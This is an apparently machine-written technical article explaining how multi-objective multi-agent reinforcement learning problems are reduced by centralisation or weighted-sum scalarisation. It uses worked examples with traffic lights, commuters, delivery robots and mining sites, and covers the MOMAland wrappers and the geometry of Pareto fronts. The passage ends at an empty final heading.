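# Reducing multi-agent, multi-objective reinforcement learning to one controller or one weighted reward

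## Tasks with several agents and several objectives

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most algorithms assume one decision-maker and one reward. Many practical tasks, such as controlling a city's traffic lights, an electricity grid or a fleet of delivery robots, involve several decision-makers and require trade-offs between several objectives. Researchers call the study of such tasks multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning.

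Engineers often simplify tasks with several agents and several objectives in two ways. Centralisation replaces the agents with one controller that sees all observations and chooses all actions. Scalarisation combines the rewards into one number, usually a weighted sum with fixed weights.

### Nine traffic lights

*Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2025) simulates a three-by-three grid of junctions with street lengths from central Athens. Each junction has its own agent, a decision-maker that uses its observations to pick one of eight signal phases, such as green for left turns from the north and south. The agent observes only 79 numbers, of which 64 describe the traffic on its approaches and 15 describe the signals at its own junction and the neighbouring ones. During training, the nine agents pool their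 experience to improve one shared policy, and afterwards each acts on its own observations. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

An objective is a quantity the designer wants to maximise. Here there are two, high speed and short queues. They often go together, but a junction can also keep its main road fast by holding a side street at red, which lengthens the queue there. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) mentions travel time, emissions and passenger discomfort, whose conflict a traffic authority would find harder to overlook.

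Pei and colleagues merged their objectives from the start. Each junction's reward is its mean speed times one weight, minus its queue length times another, and every agent receives the sum of the nine junction rewards. This is a reasonable choice for a city that wants traffic to flow across the whole grid. To see what the sum combines, we need a description of the task that keeps each junction's speed and queue length separate.

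### From one agent to many

The standard model for one agent and one objective is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines it with six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ that is at least 0 and less than 1. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action.

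A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to an action (a deterministic policy) or to probabilities over actions (a stochastic one). A run of the policy produces rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and their discounted return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 10, but with γ = 0.5 it gives only 2 because later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected return, the average of G over the randomness in the process and in the policy. Values are single numbers, so any two policies can be ranked from a given starting point. There is also always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, but this may not hold when there are several objectives.

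*MOMALAND* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a software collection of test tasks, sets out the general model for n agents and d objectives. This model, the multi-objective partially observable stochastic game, changes the Markov decision process in three places.

- All agents act at each step, and the list of their actions is the joint action. The next state depends on the whole list. Nine junctions with eight phases each have 8⁹ joint actions, about 134 million.
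- Each agent receives a local observation instead of the state. One observation may not be enough to act well, so a policy may use the agent's whole history of observations and actions.
- Each agent receives a vector reward, which has one number per objective.

Each agent's return is now also a vector, with d entries. The value of a joint policy (the list of all agents' policies) is therefore an n-by-d table with one row per agent and one column per objective. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which two commuters, X and Y, make the same trip. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, while a train costs 5 and takes 30. If both commuters take the taxi, they split the fare. If X takes the taxi and Y takes the train, the table is as follows, with negative entries because both commuters want to reduce cost and time.

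| | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| X (taxi) | −20 | −10 |
| Y (train) | −5 | −30 |

A weighted sum over objectives turns each row into one number. A single controller that chooses for both commuters keeps the columns separate, but its designer must decide how to merge the rows. For the Athens grid, the table would have nine rows and two columns, and Pei and colleagues' reward is a weighted sum of all eighteen entries.

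Under a team reward, all agents receive the same vector, so the table needs only one row. Agents with individual rewards each receive their own vector, as the commuters do.

### Comparing outcomes

Unlike numbers, vectors can't always be ranked from worst to best, but one vector is clearly better than another if it Pareto dominates it, meaning it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. For X, a shared taxi (−10, −10) dominates a taxi alone (−20, −10). Neither the shared taxi nor the train (−5, −30) dominates the other, since the shared taxi saves time and the train saves money. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates, so from any outcome on the front, improving one objective makes at least one other worse.

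This definition applies directly to joint policies when the agents share a team reward, but not when they have individual rewards, because a joint policy can then be on the front for one agent and dominated for another. One proposed solution, the Pareto-Nash equilibrium, requires each agent's vector to be on the front that agent can reach while the others keep their policies fixed. In *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that this condition is too weak for cooperative tasks. In their example, every joint policy in a certain class meets the condition, but only a small part of the class offers the team a sensible trade-off.

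Choosing among undominated outcomes requires a judgment of how much each is worth. A utility function expresses this judgment by assigning a number to each vector of outcomes. The usual minimal assumption is that a better score on an objective never lowers utility. A weighted sum is a linear utility function whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. A user who needs a minimum score on one objective, and gets nothing from falling just short, has a non-linear utility function.

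Agents can receive the same reward but derive different utility from it. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of friends who let software agents pick a joint holiday. Everyone gets the same hotel, distance to the beach and hours of sun, but each friend values that package differently. The researchers therefore classify problems by two kinds of reward (team and individual) and three kinds of utility. Agents may share one utility function, each may serve its own user, or a designer may judge the result by some measure of social welfare, such as fairness among road users. If the agents share both reward and utility, a single agent choosing joint actions could replace them without changing what counts as a solution. That agent's problem can still be much harder than an ordinary single-agent one, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

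### Two ways to average

Outcomes vary from run to run, so a utility function can be applied either before or after averaging over runs. G denotes the vector of discounted returns from one run, u the utility function and E the average over runs.

- Utility of the average: u(E[G]). Average the returns first, then apply the utility function. The literature calls this scalarised expected returns, or SER.
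- Average utility: E[u(G)]. Apply the utility function to each run, then average. The literature calls this expected scalarised returns, or ESR.

Suppose a commuter gets utility 1 if a trip costs at most 15 and takes at most 20, and utility 0 otherwise. Each morning the commuter flips a coin to choose between taking a taxi alone and taking the train. The average cost is 12.5 and the average time is 20, so the utility of the average is 1. But every taxi ride is too expensive and every train ride is too slow, so the average utility is 0.

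The right formula depends on whether the user cares about the average over many trips, as with a monthly travel budget, or about each trip, as when they must not be late on any day. Most work on several objectives uses the utility of the average. For a weighted sum, both formulas give the same result because fixed weights can be applied before or after averaging: with a weight vector w, w·E[G] = E[w·G].

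Once each agent has a utility function, the usual notion of a stable outcome is the Nash equilibrium, a joint policy in which no agent can raise its own utility by changing only its own policy. Let both commuters put weight 0.7 on cost and 0.3 on time. A shared taxi is then worth −10 to each, the train −12.5 and a taxi alone −17. If both take the taxi, neither gains by moving to the train. If both take the train, neither gains by moving to the taxi, because the one who moved would pay the full fare. Both patterns are Nash equilibria, although both commuters would be better off in the first. (With non-linear utility functions and the utility of the average, there may be no equilibrium at all.)

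Wang and colleagues give a driving example that mixes the trade-off between objectives with the coordination of agents. Two cars meet at a junction without signals. If both put most weight on efficiency, they may collide, and if both put most weight on safety, they may both wait. The good outcome is for one car to yield and the other to go. They conclude that agents should have different weights. That is one way to determine which car yields, but the example does not show that a common weighted sum causes the problem. The good outcome can score best under the same weights for both cars, and the difficulty is that two separate drivers have to settle which of them yields.

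### Scoring a set of solutions

If the user's weights are unknown during training, an algorithm can return a set of policies to choose from later. Comparing two algorithms then means comparing two sets of policies, and researchers mainly use three measures to do this.

Suppose a team of delivery robots has two objectives, parcels delivered and energy saved, and two policies that score P = (4, 1) and Q = (1, 4). Three measures can evaluate this set of policies. The first is the number of undominated solutions, here 2. The second is hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that the set dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. From (0, 0), P and Q each cover a rectangle of area 4, and the rectangles overlap in a square of area 1, so the hypervolume is 7. The third is expected utility, the average utility a user gets from picking the best policy for each randomly drawn set of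 weights. If the weights are equally likely to be all on parcels, all on energy or half on each, the best scores are 4, 4 and 2.5, so the expected utility is 3.5.

Now add a third policy to P and Q, either M = (2, 2) or N = (3, 3).

| Set | Number of solutions | Hypervolume | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 2 | 7 | 3.50 |
| P, Q, M | 3 | 8 | 3.50 |
| P, Q, N | 3 | 11 | 3.67 |

M raises the first two measures but leaves the third unchanged, because no weights make M the best choice. At equal weights, for example, M scores 2 while P and Q score 2.5. Yet a user who needs at least 2 on both objectives would choose M over P or Q. Expected utility over weights reflects only gains that matter to users with linear utility, so it favors methods based on weighted sums. It also depends on a guess about which weights users will have.

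Hayes and colleagues point out that hypervolume doesn't correspond to anything a user would recognise as value, and that a single extra policy at the far end of one objective can increase it greatly even if nobody wants that policy. In their experiment with a water reservoir, one training step almost doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%. Hypervolumes are also comparable only when they share a reference point. Felten and colleagues recommend no single measure, because reducing a set of policies to one number always introduces some bias. In practice, researchers report several measures.

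### How the field took shape

It was long unclear whether several objectives needed special treatment. The "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, holds that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. Starting from this hypothesis, Roijers and colleagues accepted that some tasks have a natural single reward, such as money for a trading program, but they identified three cases in which converting several objectives to one number fails.

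In the first case, the weights are unknown during training. A transport authority might convert both delay and pollution into money, but buy its pollution credits on a market where the price changes daily. Preparing a set of policies in advance may then take less computation than training a new one every morning. In the second case, nobody can state the weights, because the decision involves something hard to quantify, like a spoiled view, or because committee members disagree. In the third case, the weights are known but the utility function is non-linear. Rewards then no longer add up step by step, and the standard algorithms need them to.

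The survey also argued for using the user's utility to decide what an algorithm should produce, instead of assuming that the answer is always the Pareto front. Rădulescu and colleagues extended that approach to several agents in 2019. *The World is a Multi-Objective Multi-Agent System* (Rădulescu, 2024) lists individual rewards with unknown utility functions as an open problem. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) still call the intersection of multi-agent and multi-objective learning "comparatively under-explored". They report that early studies were mostly tied to particular applications, and often either reduced the objectives to one number, as in traffic signal control, or let each agent learn independently, as in home energy management.

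Felten and colleagues make the same observation about practice: people often hard-code a trade-off or centralise all decisions in a single agent. The explanation that Hayes and colleagues offer for the first habit is mundane. Most available algorithms optimise one objective, so designers write one reward, train, look at the behaviour, and adjust the reward until the behaviour is acceptable. They raise five objections to this routine:

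- it searches the possible trade-offs half blind;
- it leaves engineers to make choices that belong to the people affected;
- it makes decisions hard to explain afterwards;
- it cannot express every kind of preference;
- it requires retraining when preferences change.

These objections to weighted sums are not equally strong. Training policies for many different weights and letting users choose among them largely answers the first, second and fifth. Keeping separate estimates for each objective helps with the third, even if a weighted sum determines the final choice. Searching over weights cannot answer the fourth, because some preferences cannot be expressed by any choice of weights.

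## How the two reductions are built

Suppose two delivery robots each earn their own reward for two objectives, parcels delivered and energy saved. At one step, the first robot earns (3, −1) and the second earns (1, −2), where the negative numbers stand for energy used. With n robots and d objectives, the rewards form an n-by-d table.

| | Parcels | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Robot 2 | 1 | −2 |

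Centralisation adds the two robots' rows, which gives a single controller the reward (4, −3). Scalarisation multiplies each column by a weight and then adds across each row. With weights of 0.7 for parcels and 0.3 for energy, the first robot's reward becomes 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.8 and the second's becomes 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. Applying both reductions gives 1.9 in either order, because 1.8 + 0.1 equals 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3.

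The same arithmetic holds for whole runs because returns and values are sums and averages of rewards. Weighting or adding the rewards at every step has the same effect as weighting the columns or adding the rows of the final value table. Both reductions can therefore modify the rewards as they arrive, without changing the learning algorithm.

Centralisation can also average the agents' reward rows instead of summing them. If the number of agents, n, is fixed, this divides every summed reward by n and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Centralisation must also merge the agents' observations and actions, which scalarisation leaves unchanged.

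### Four types of problem

Applying neither reduction, either one, or both gives four types of problem. Each type has its own test tasks and its own software for solving them.

| Reductions applied | Table | Type of problem | Test tasks | Solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n by d | Several agents, several objectives | MOMAland | A few baselines in MOMAland |
| Centralisation | 1 by d | One agent, several objectives | MO-Gymnasium | MORL-Baselines |
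| Scalarisation | n by 1 | Several agents, one objective | PettingZoo | EpyMARL |
| Both | 1 by 1 | One agent, one objective | Gymnasium | Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL |

The last column explains much of the appeal of the reductions. When Felten and colleagues introduced MOMAland, they knew of few algorithms for the unreduced problem and no library devoted to it. The other three types have mature software. *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Felten, Alegre and colleagues, presents more than 20 single-agent, multi-objective tasks and a set of algorithms that all run on them. An engineer who centralises a task in the right format can try these algorithms without rewriting them.

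### The two wrappers in MOMAland

MOMAland implements each reduction as a wrapper, code that sits between a task and a learning algorithm and changes the data passed between them.

The LineariseReward wrapper takes a weight vector for each agent and, at every step, replaces that agent's vector reward with its weighted sum. It leaves observations and actions unchanged, so the result is an ordinary multi-agent task. The replacement takes one line in *Source code for momaland.utils.parallel_wrappers*, published by the Farama Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains MOMAland. The code does not check that the weights are non-negative or sum to 1.

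The CentraliseAgent wrapper joins the agents' observations into one list, or uses the global state if the task provides one. It sums or averages the agents' vector rewards objective by objective. The controller returns a list with one action per agent or, optionally, a single number that stands for the joint action.

Two details of this wrapper can change the task. It applies the first agent's observation and action format to all agents, so it suits only agents of the same kind. It also ends the controller's run as soon as one agent's run ends. In a task where robots break down one by one, the controller would get no training in managing the remaining robots.

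The wrappers also make different assumptions about users, which are listed in a table on the Farama Foundation's *Learning algorithms* page. Scalarisation works with team or individual rewards, but it assumes linear utility and produces one policy for each choice of weights. Centralisation assumes the agents form a team, but the team can have any utility function because the learning algorithm still receives the objectives separately. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for momaland.utils.aec_wrappers* has separate reward wrappers for turn-based tasks, such as board games, but no wrapper for centralisation.

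### Different weights for different agents

LineariseReward lets each agent have its own weights. *An API standard for multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning (MOMARL)*, from the Farama Foundation, gives an example with three walking robots in which the first walker puts most of its weight on its second objective and the second walker puts most of its weight on its first objective. When weights differ between agents like this, the order of the two reductions matters.

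If the first delivery robot keeps the weights (0.7, 0.3) and the second robot gets (0.2, 0.8), the second robot's reward of (1, −2) is now worth 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4, and the total falls from 1.9 to 0.4. Suppose the robots swap rewards at the next step.

| Step | Robot 1 earns | Robot 2 earns | Summed reward | Total with separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, −1), worth 1.8 | (1, −2), worth −1.4 | (4, −3) | 0.4 |
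| 2 | (1, −2), worth 0.1 | (3, −1), worth −0.2 | (4, −3) | −0.1 |

A single weight vector on the summed reward can match either step alone. Weights of about (0.486, 0.514), for example, turn (4, −3) into 0.4. But the summed reward is the same at both steps, so no fixed weight vector can produce both 0.4 and −0.1. The same is true of any other formula based only on the sum, because the sum does not record which robot earned what.

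An engineer who wants one controller and separate weights therefore needs to apply each robot's weights before adding the rewards. With a team reward the order doesn't matter, because both robots receive the same vector. The total is then twice that vector's score under the average weights, here (0.45, 0.55). This equivalence holds only for a controller that maximises the total. If the robots learn separately, each pursues its own weighted reward, and they may settle on a joint policy that isn't optimal under any single weight vector.

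### Training once for each weight vector

Each choice of weights produces one policy. To get a set of policies, an engineer can put the reduction inside an outer loop that repeats training with different weights. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes the underlying idea as splitting a multi-objective problem into many single-objective problems, each aimed at a different region of the Pareto front.

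The outer-loop algorithm that Felten and colleagues supply with MOMAland is for agents that share a team reward. It trains them with MAPPO, short for multi-agent proximal policy optimisation. MAPPO shifts each agent's policy, in small steps, towards actions that turned out better than expected. The expectation comes from a value estimate that uses all agents' observations, which makes MAPPO a method of centralised training with decentralised execution. The algorithm starts with an empty set of policies and repeats these steps:

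1. Choose a weight vector, either from a fixed list, at random or in response to the outcomes so far.
2. Normalise the rewards, so that objectives measured in large numbers do not drown out the others.
3. Apply the weights with LineariseReward.
4. Train a joint policy with MAPPO until it meets a stopping criterion.
5. Run the trained policy on the original task, without normalisation or weights, and average the vector returns.
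6. Keep the policy if no outcome found so far dominates its own.

Step 5 is necessary because the training scores are single numbers in altered units, so scores from different weights are not comparable. Step 6 is necessary because MAPPO often stops short of the maximum. A policy that maximised a weighted sum with positive weights could not be dominated, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. The published pseudocode only checks whether an old policy dominates a new one. To return an undominated set, an implementation must also remove old policies that a new one dominates.

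The algorithm keeps the agents separate, so it uses only scalarisation. An engineer could centralise the task first and replace MAPPO with a single-agent algorithm without changing the rest of the loop.

### What normalising does to the weights

MOMAland's normalising wrapper divides each reward by the standard deviation of that reward's running discounted total. If this standard deviation is σⱼ for objective j, a weight of wⱼ on the normalised reward acts like a weight of wⱼ/σⱼ on the original one.

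Suppose the running total has a standard deviation of 10 for parcels and 2 for energy. Weights of (0.5, 0.5) then act like 0.05 and 0.25, so a unit of energy counts five times as much as a parcel. Equal weights mean a typical swing in parcels is worth as much as a typical swing in energy. A user who wants to trade one parcel for one unit of energy needs normalised weights of about (0.83, 0.17).

This hardly matters to a user who picks from a finished set of policies. With fixed divisors, every weight vector on the original rewards has an equivalent on the normalised ones, so the loop can still reach the same trade-offs, and step 5 reports the outcomes in their original units. It matters much more to a user who sets the weights in advance, such as a transport authority with a known price for pollution.

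The divisors are not fixed. The Farama Foundation warns that the scaling depends on past runs and will be wrong if the wrapper is new or the policy has recently changed. The outer loop creates a new wrapper for each weight vector, so the same weights can produce slightly different trade-offs in two training runs. The wrapper also normalises each agent's rewards separately. If the robots have individual rewards, their divisors may differ, and the same weights would then produce different trade-offs for different robots. Adding the robots' rewards before weighting them would no longer give the same total as weighting them first.

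Some algorithms normalise later. *PCHC* (2026), which trains a controller for humanoid robots, normalises each objective's advantage before applying the weights. An advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected. Here too, the weights apply to typical variations instead of original units.

### How many weight vectors a grid needs

The simplest list of weight vectors is an evenly spaced grid. With a step of 0.1, choosing weights means distributing ten tenths among the objectives. *The MOEADr Package* (2018), which describes software for optimising several objectives, gives the general count for d objectives and a step of 1/h as the binomial coefficient

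N = C(h + d − 1, d − 1).

| Objectives | Weight vectors with step 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 66 |
| 4 | 286 |
| 5 | 1,001 |

Each of these vectors requires a full training run. If a run takes two hours, 11 runs fit into a day on one machine, but 1,001 take almost twelve weeks. Halving the step to 0.05 raises the count for five objectives to 10,626. With a step of 0.1 and separate weights for each agent, there are 11⁹ combinations, or about 2.4 billion, for two objectives and nine agents, such as the nine traffic lights in Athens.

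Many of these runs would be redundant. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that different weights can lead to the same or similar solutions. In MOMAland's demonstration, 20 weight vectors yielded only four undominated policies. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (2024) proposes a rule based on this redundancy that stops the search once the number of distinct undominated points is small relative to the number of grid intervals.

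### Optimistic linear support

Optimistic linear support uses the outcomes found so far to decide which weights to try next. Suppose the delivery fleet again has policies P = (4, 1), Q = (1, 4) and N = (3, 3), and no other policy does better under any weights. Let w be the weight on parcels and 1 − w the weight on energy.

1. Train at the two extremes, w = 1 and w = 0. This finds P and Q.
2. Find the weight at which the best known policy changes, called a corner weight. P scores 1 + 3w and Q scores 4 − 3w, so the corner is at w = 0.5, where both score 2.5.
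3. Work out how much a new policy could gain there. If P and Q are the best policies at the extremes, no policy can get more than 4 on either objective. A new policy could therefore score at most 4 at w = 0.5, a gain of 1.5.
4. Train at w = 0.5. This finds N, which scores 3 and creates new corners at w = 1/3 and w = 2/3.
5. At both new corners the best known score is 3, and the results so far limit any new policy to 3.33. Train at both, find no improvement and stop.

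This takes five training runs. A grid with a step of 0.1 takes eleven and finds the same three policies, P and Q four times each and N three times. The grid also cannot rule out a fourth policy at a weight between its points, whereas checking the corners can. Between two corners, the best known score is linear in the weights, while the best achievable score is convex. The gap between them is therefore largest at a corner, so if no corner allows an improvement, no other weight does.

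When several corners remain, the algorithm first trains at the one with the largest possible gain. It can also skip corners whose possible gain is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the example would end after three runs.

The assurance depends on exact solutions, which deep learning does not provide. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016) combined optimistic linear support with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return from each action. They changed the network to estimate each action's return separately for each objective, because optimistic linear support needs the whole vector of returns to locate the corners. The learner's errors have no known limit, so they calculated the possible gains as if all earlier results were optimal and used these gains only as a guide. If training at w = 1 had stopped at a policy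 with 3 parcels, the calculated gains would be too small, and the algorithm might skip a useful corner.

Mossalam and colleagues also saved time by starting each run from the network trained for the nearest earlier reward weights. They tested this on a task in which a submarine chooses between nearby small treasures and distant large ones. Starting from scratch gave the largest errors. Copying every layer except the last worked better than copying the whole network, because full copying did badly when the copied policy was already optimal for the new reward weights.

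The method changes little of the underlying solver, so it suits fields that already have good single-objective algorithms. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) uses the deep version for this reason.

### Spacing the outcomes evenly

Optimistic linear support looks for policies that are best for some weights. If there are very many such policies, a user with time for only ten runs may prefer ten outcomes spread evenly along the front. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) explain in *SURF* that evenly spaced weights rarely achieve this. As the weight moves from 0 to 1, a small change may move the best outcome a long way in one region of the front and hardly at all in another.

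Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to space the weights by how far the outcome moves along the front. Let Φ(w) be the fraction of the front's length that the outcome has covered when the weight reaches w. The weights that give equally spaced values of Φ from 0 to 1 divide the front into stretches of equal length. Φ is usually unknown, so their algorithm trains with an initial set of weights, estimates Φ from the distances between neighbouring outcomes, and then chooses better weights. In tests on simulated control tasks and language models, it covered the front more evenly than the methods they compared it with, for the same amount of training. Their convergence guarantee covers two objectives and requires the outcome to move smoothly with the weight. The fleet example doesn't meet this requirement, because the outcome stays at N for all weights between 1/3 and 2/3 and then jumps to P.

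### One network for all weights

All these methods still train once per weight vector. But a robot's movements have the same effects whatever the weights, so experience gathered under one weight vector is informative about the others.

Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, calculated how much data all weight vectors need together. The setting is a single agent with S states, A actions, d known reward functions with values between 0 and 1, and a simulator that can be queried from any state. One dataset must yield, for every possible weight vector, a policy within ε of the best. Apart from constants and minor logarithmic factors, the number of simulated steps this takes in the worst case is

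(S·A·H³/ε²) × min(S, 1 + ln d), where H = 1/(1 − γ).

Going from two objectives to five raises 1 + ln d from 1.7 to 2.6, while the grid grows from 11 weight vectors to 1,001. The grid therefore needs so much data mostly because each run starts afresh. The formula measures only data, not the computing time needed to find each policy.

A weight-conditioned network is a practical way to share experience. It takes the weights as input alongside the observation, so one set of parameters represents a different policy for each weight vector. During training, the algorithm varies the weights and uses the current ones to calculate the reward. After training, a user can change the behaviour by changing the weights. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) applies this method to humanoid robots.

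The value estimate also needs the weights as input, because the same situation can be promising for a user who cares about speed and poor for one who cares about saving energy. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024) replaces the separate policy and value networks for each objective with a single policy network and a single value network, both of which take the weights as input.

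Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied weights that change while the agent is already at work. An outer loop suits this case badly because it spends time preparing for weights that may never arise, which leaves less time for the current ones. Wang and colleagues raise a related objection, that MOMAland's loop needs a new training run for any weights outside its list. This is a serious drawback if the exact weights matter, but a user may be content with the best policy already in the set.

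Sharing one network is difficult with a weighted sum because a tiny change in the weights can completely change the best policy, as at w = 2/3 in the fleet example, and the network has to represent both policies. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proved that, under mild conditions and with finitely many states, a certain non-linear scalarisation gives each choice of weights exactly one best outcome, which changes gradually with the weights.

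Training can also narrow the range of weights that the network learns about. Some algorithms reuse a run by replacing the requested weights with ones that match the trade-off the agent achieved. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this narrowing in a simulated hopping robot that falls within a few dozen steps. The network trains on the single narrow trade-off that the fall produced, whatever trade-offs the algorithm requested during the run.

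For several agents, *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (2025) describes MO-MIX, in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions for the given weights and another network combines these estimates into a value for the joint action. Wang and colleagues object that MO-MIX cannot handle continuous actions and relies on the strong assumption that the best joint action consists of each agent's individually best action. In their own method, each agent draws its weights from a distribution that depends on its local observation, and training adjusts the distribution to improve the team's result.

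Xia and Herrmann use two sets of weights. Fixed team weights define the team's score as a weighted sum of the objectives, while each agent's own weights only guide its learning. A shared value estimate keeps the objectives separate and measures how much each agent contributed to each one by comparing its action with alternatives while holding the other agents' actions fixed. Training then adjusts each agent's weights according to whether the resulting change in its policy improves the team's score.

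## Theory: which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

An algorithm that trains on weighted sums can find only outcomes that are best under some set of weights, however it picks the weights. For more than a decade, researchers have disagreed about whether this excludes any outcome a user might want. The answer depends mainly on whether policies may use randomness.

### Three mining sites

Roijers and colleagues imagine a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three sites. One has only the first mineral, another only the second, and the third has both but less in total. Suppose the minerals are copper and zinc, and the sites yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) tonnes. No site dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. The owner may well prefer the mixed site because it gives every client something.

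Let w be the weight on copper and 1 − w the weight on zinc. The copper site scores 10w, the zinc site scores 10(1 − w), and the mixed site scores 4 whatever the weights. Since either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, one of the single-mineral sites always scores 5 or more, so no weights make the mixed site the best choice.

The reason is visible on a plot with copper on the horizontal axis and zinc on the vertical one. All outcomes with the same weighted score c lie on the straight line wx + (1 − w)y = c. The weights set the line's tilt, and a higher score moves it up and to the right. Maximising the weighted sum means moving the line outwards as far as possible while it still touches an outcome. It is then a supporting line, with no outcomes beyond it. The copper and zinc sites both lie on the line x + y = 10, while the mixed site lies below it, on x + y = 8. Any line through the mixed site with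 non-negative weights has at least one other site beyond it, so the mixed site has no supporting line and lies in a dent in the front.

Dents can also matter when people choose among finished designs. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an automated search for better agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and lets it carry out tasks. A team that must choose one harness can't average two, so a weighted sum could miss a good compromise, and the search uses another scalarisation partly for this reason. On one benchmark, however, the front held two harnesses early in the search and only one at the end. A front needs at least three outcomes to have a dent, because when there are only two, each is the best on one objective and a weighted sum can find both.

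### What a coin flip changes

Suppose the company flips a coin to choose between the copper site and the zinc site. Its average yield is (5, 5), more of both minerals than the mixed site offers. If the owner accepts coin flips and cares about averages, the mixed site is no longer on the Pareto front, and the owner loses nothing if a weighted sum never selects it.

A company that picks a site every month can alternate between copper and zinc instead of flipping a coin. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from White (1982). If the yields are monthly and the discount factor γ is 0.9, alternating is worth 52.6 for copper and 47.4 for zinc, while the mixed site is worth 40 for each. Alternating beats the mixed site on both minerals whenever γ is above 2/3.

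The coin flip generalises to any single decision-maker with finitely many states and actions. The average returns that stochastic policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, finitely many corners and no dents. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) include a short proof in three steps.

1. For each policy, record the share of discounted time it spends in state s taking action a. These shares, μ(s, a), are the policy's occupancy measure.
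2. The value on each objective is the sum of μ(s, a) times the reward for that objective, divided by 1 − γ. Averaging two occupancy measures therefore averages the values on all objectives at once.
3. The possible occupancy measures are the non-negative numbers that satisfy a balance equation for each state: time spent there must equal time from starting there plus time from arriving there. Finitely many linear conditions of this kind define a polytope, and its corners belong to deterministic policies. Step 2 turns it into a polytope of values.

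It remains to find weights for which a given Pareto-optimal outcome R maximises the weighted sum. Because R is Pareto-optimal, it is the only achievable outcome at least as good as R on every objective, so it has the largest total among such outcomes. By the duality theorem of linear programming, each requirement "at least as good as R on objective i" then has a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 such that R maximises the weighted sum with weights 1 + λᵢ over all achievable outcomes. These weights are all positive, and dividing them by their total makes them sum to 1. For the coin flip worth (5, 5), the resulting weights are 0.5 and 0.5.

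Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set is convex for stochastic policies that depend only on the current state. They presented this as correcting a long-held belief that the set has an irregular shape, and cited Roijers and colleagues among those who held it. Roijers and colleagues had already shown that a policy can reach the whole front by picking one of several deterministic policies at random at the start. They concluded that the policies found by weighted sums fall short only when the user wants several policies to choose from, may have a non-linear utility function, and allows only deterministic policies. Lu and colleagues also noted that convexity follows from results on constrained decision processes from as early as 1983. Much of the disagreement thus came from not stating whether policies could be random.

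### Walking along the front

The polytope also makes it possible to compute the front without trying many weights. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, proved that neighbouring corners almost always belong to deterministic policies that differ in a single state. Their algorithm solves one weighted-sum problem to find a first corner and its deterministic policy. It then evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from that one in a single state, keeps the edges and faces that lie on the front, and repeats this at each new corner. In a problem with five states and five actions, a policy has 20 such neighbours, out of 3,125 deterministic policies.

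Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, found the same geometry in tasks judged by their long-run average cost. They also showed that a policy can reach any outcome on the edge between two neighbouring corners by randomising in just one state, and they gave a formula for the probabilities. If the first corner's policy spends 20% of its time in that state and the second's spends 30%, the combined policy lands halfway between them by following the first with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4 whenever it is in that state. If a user's utility always rises when one objective improves and the others stay the same, the best outcome is a mixture of at most as many deterministic policies as there are objectives, even when the utility function is non-linear.

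Both methods require a known transition function, which a learning algorithm usually lacks. But they confirm that the front has a simple structure and that weighted sums can reach every vertex of it.

### Where the theorem stops

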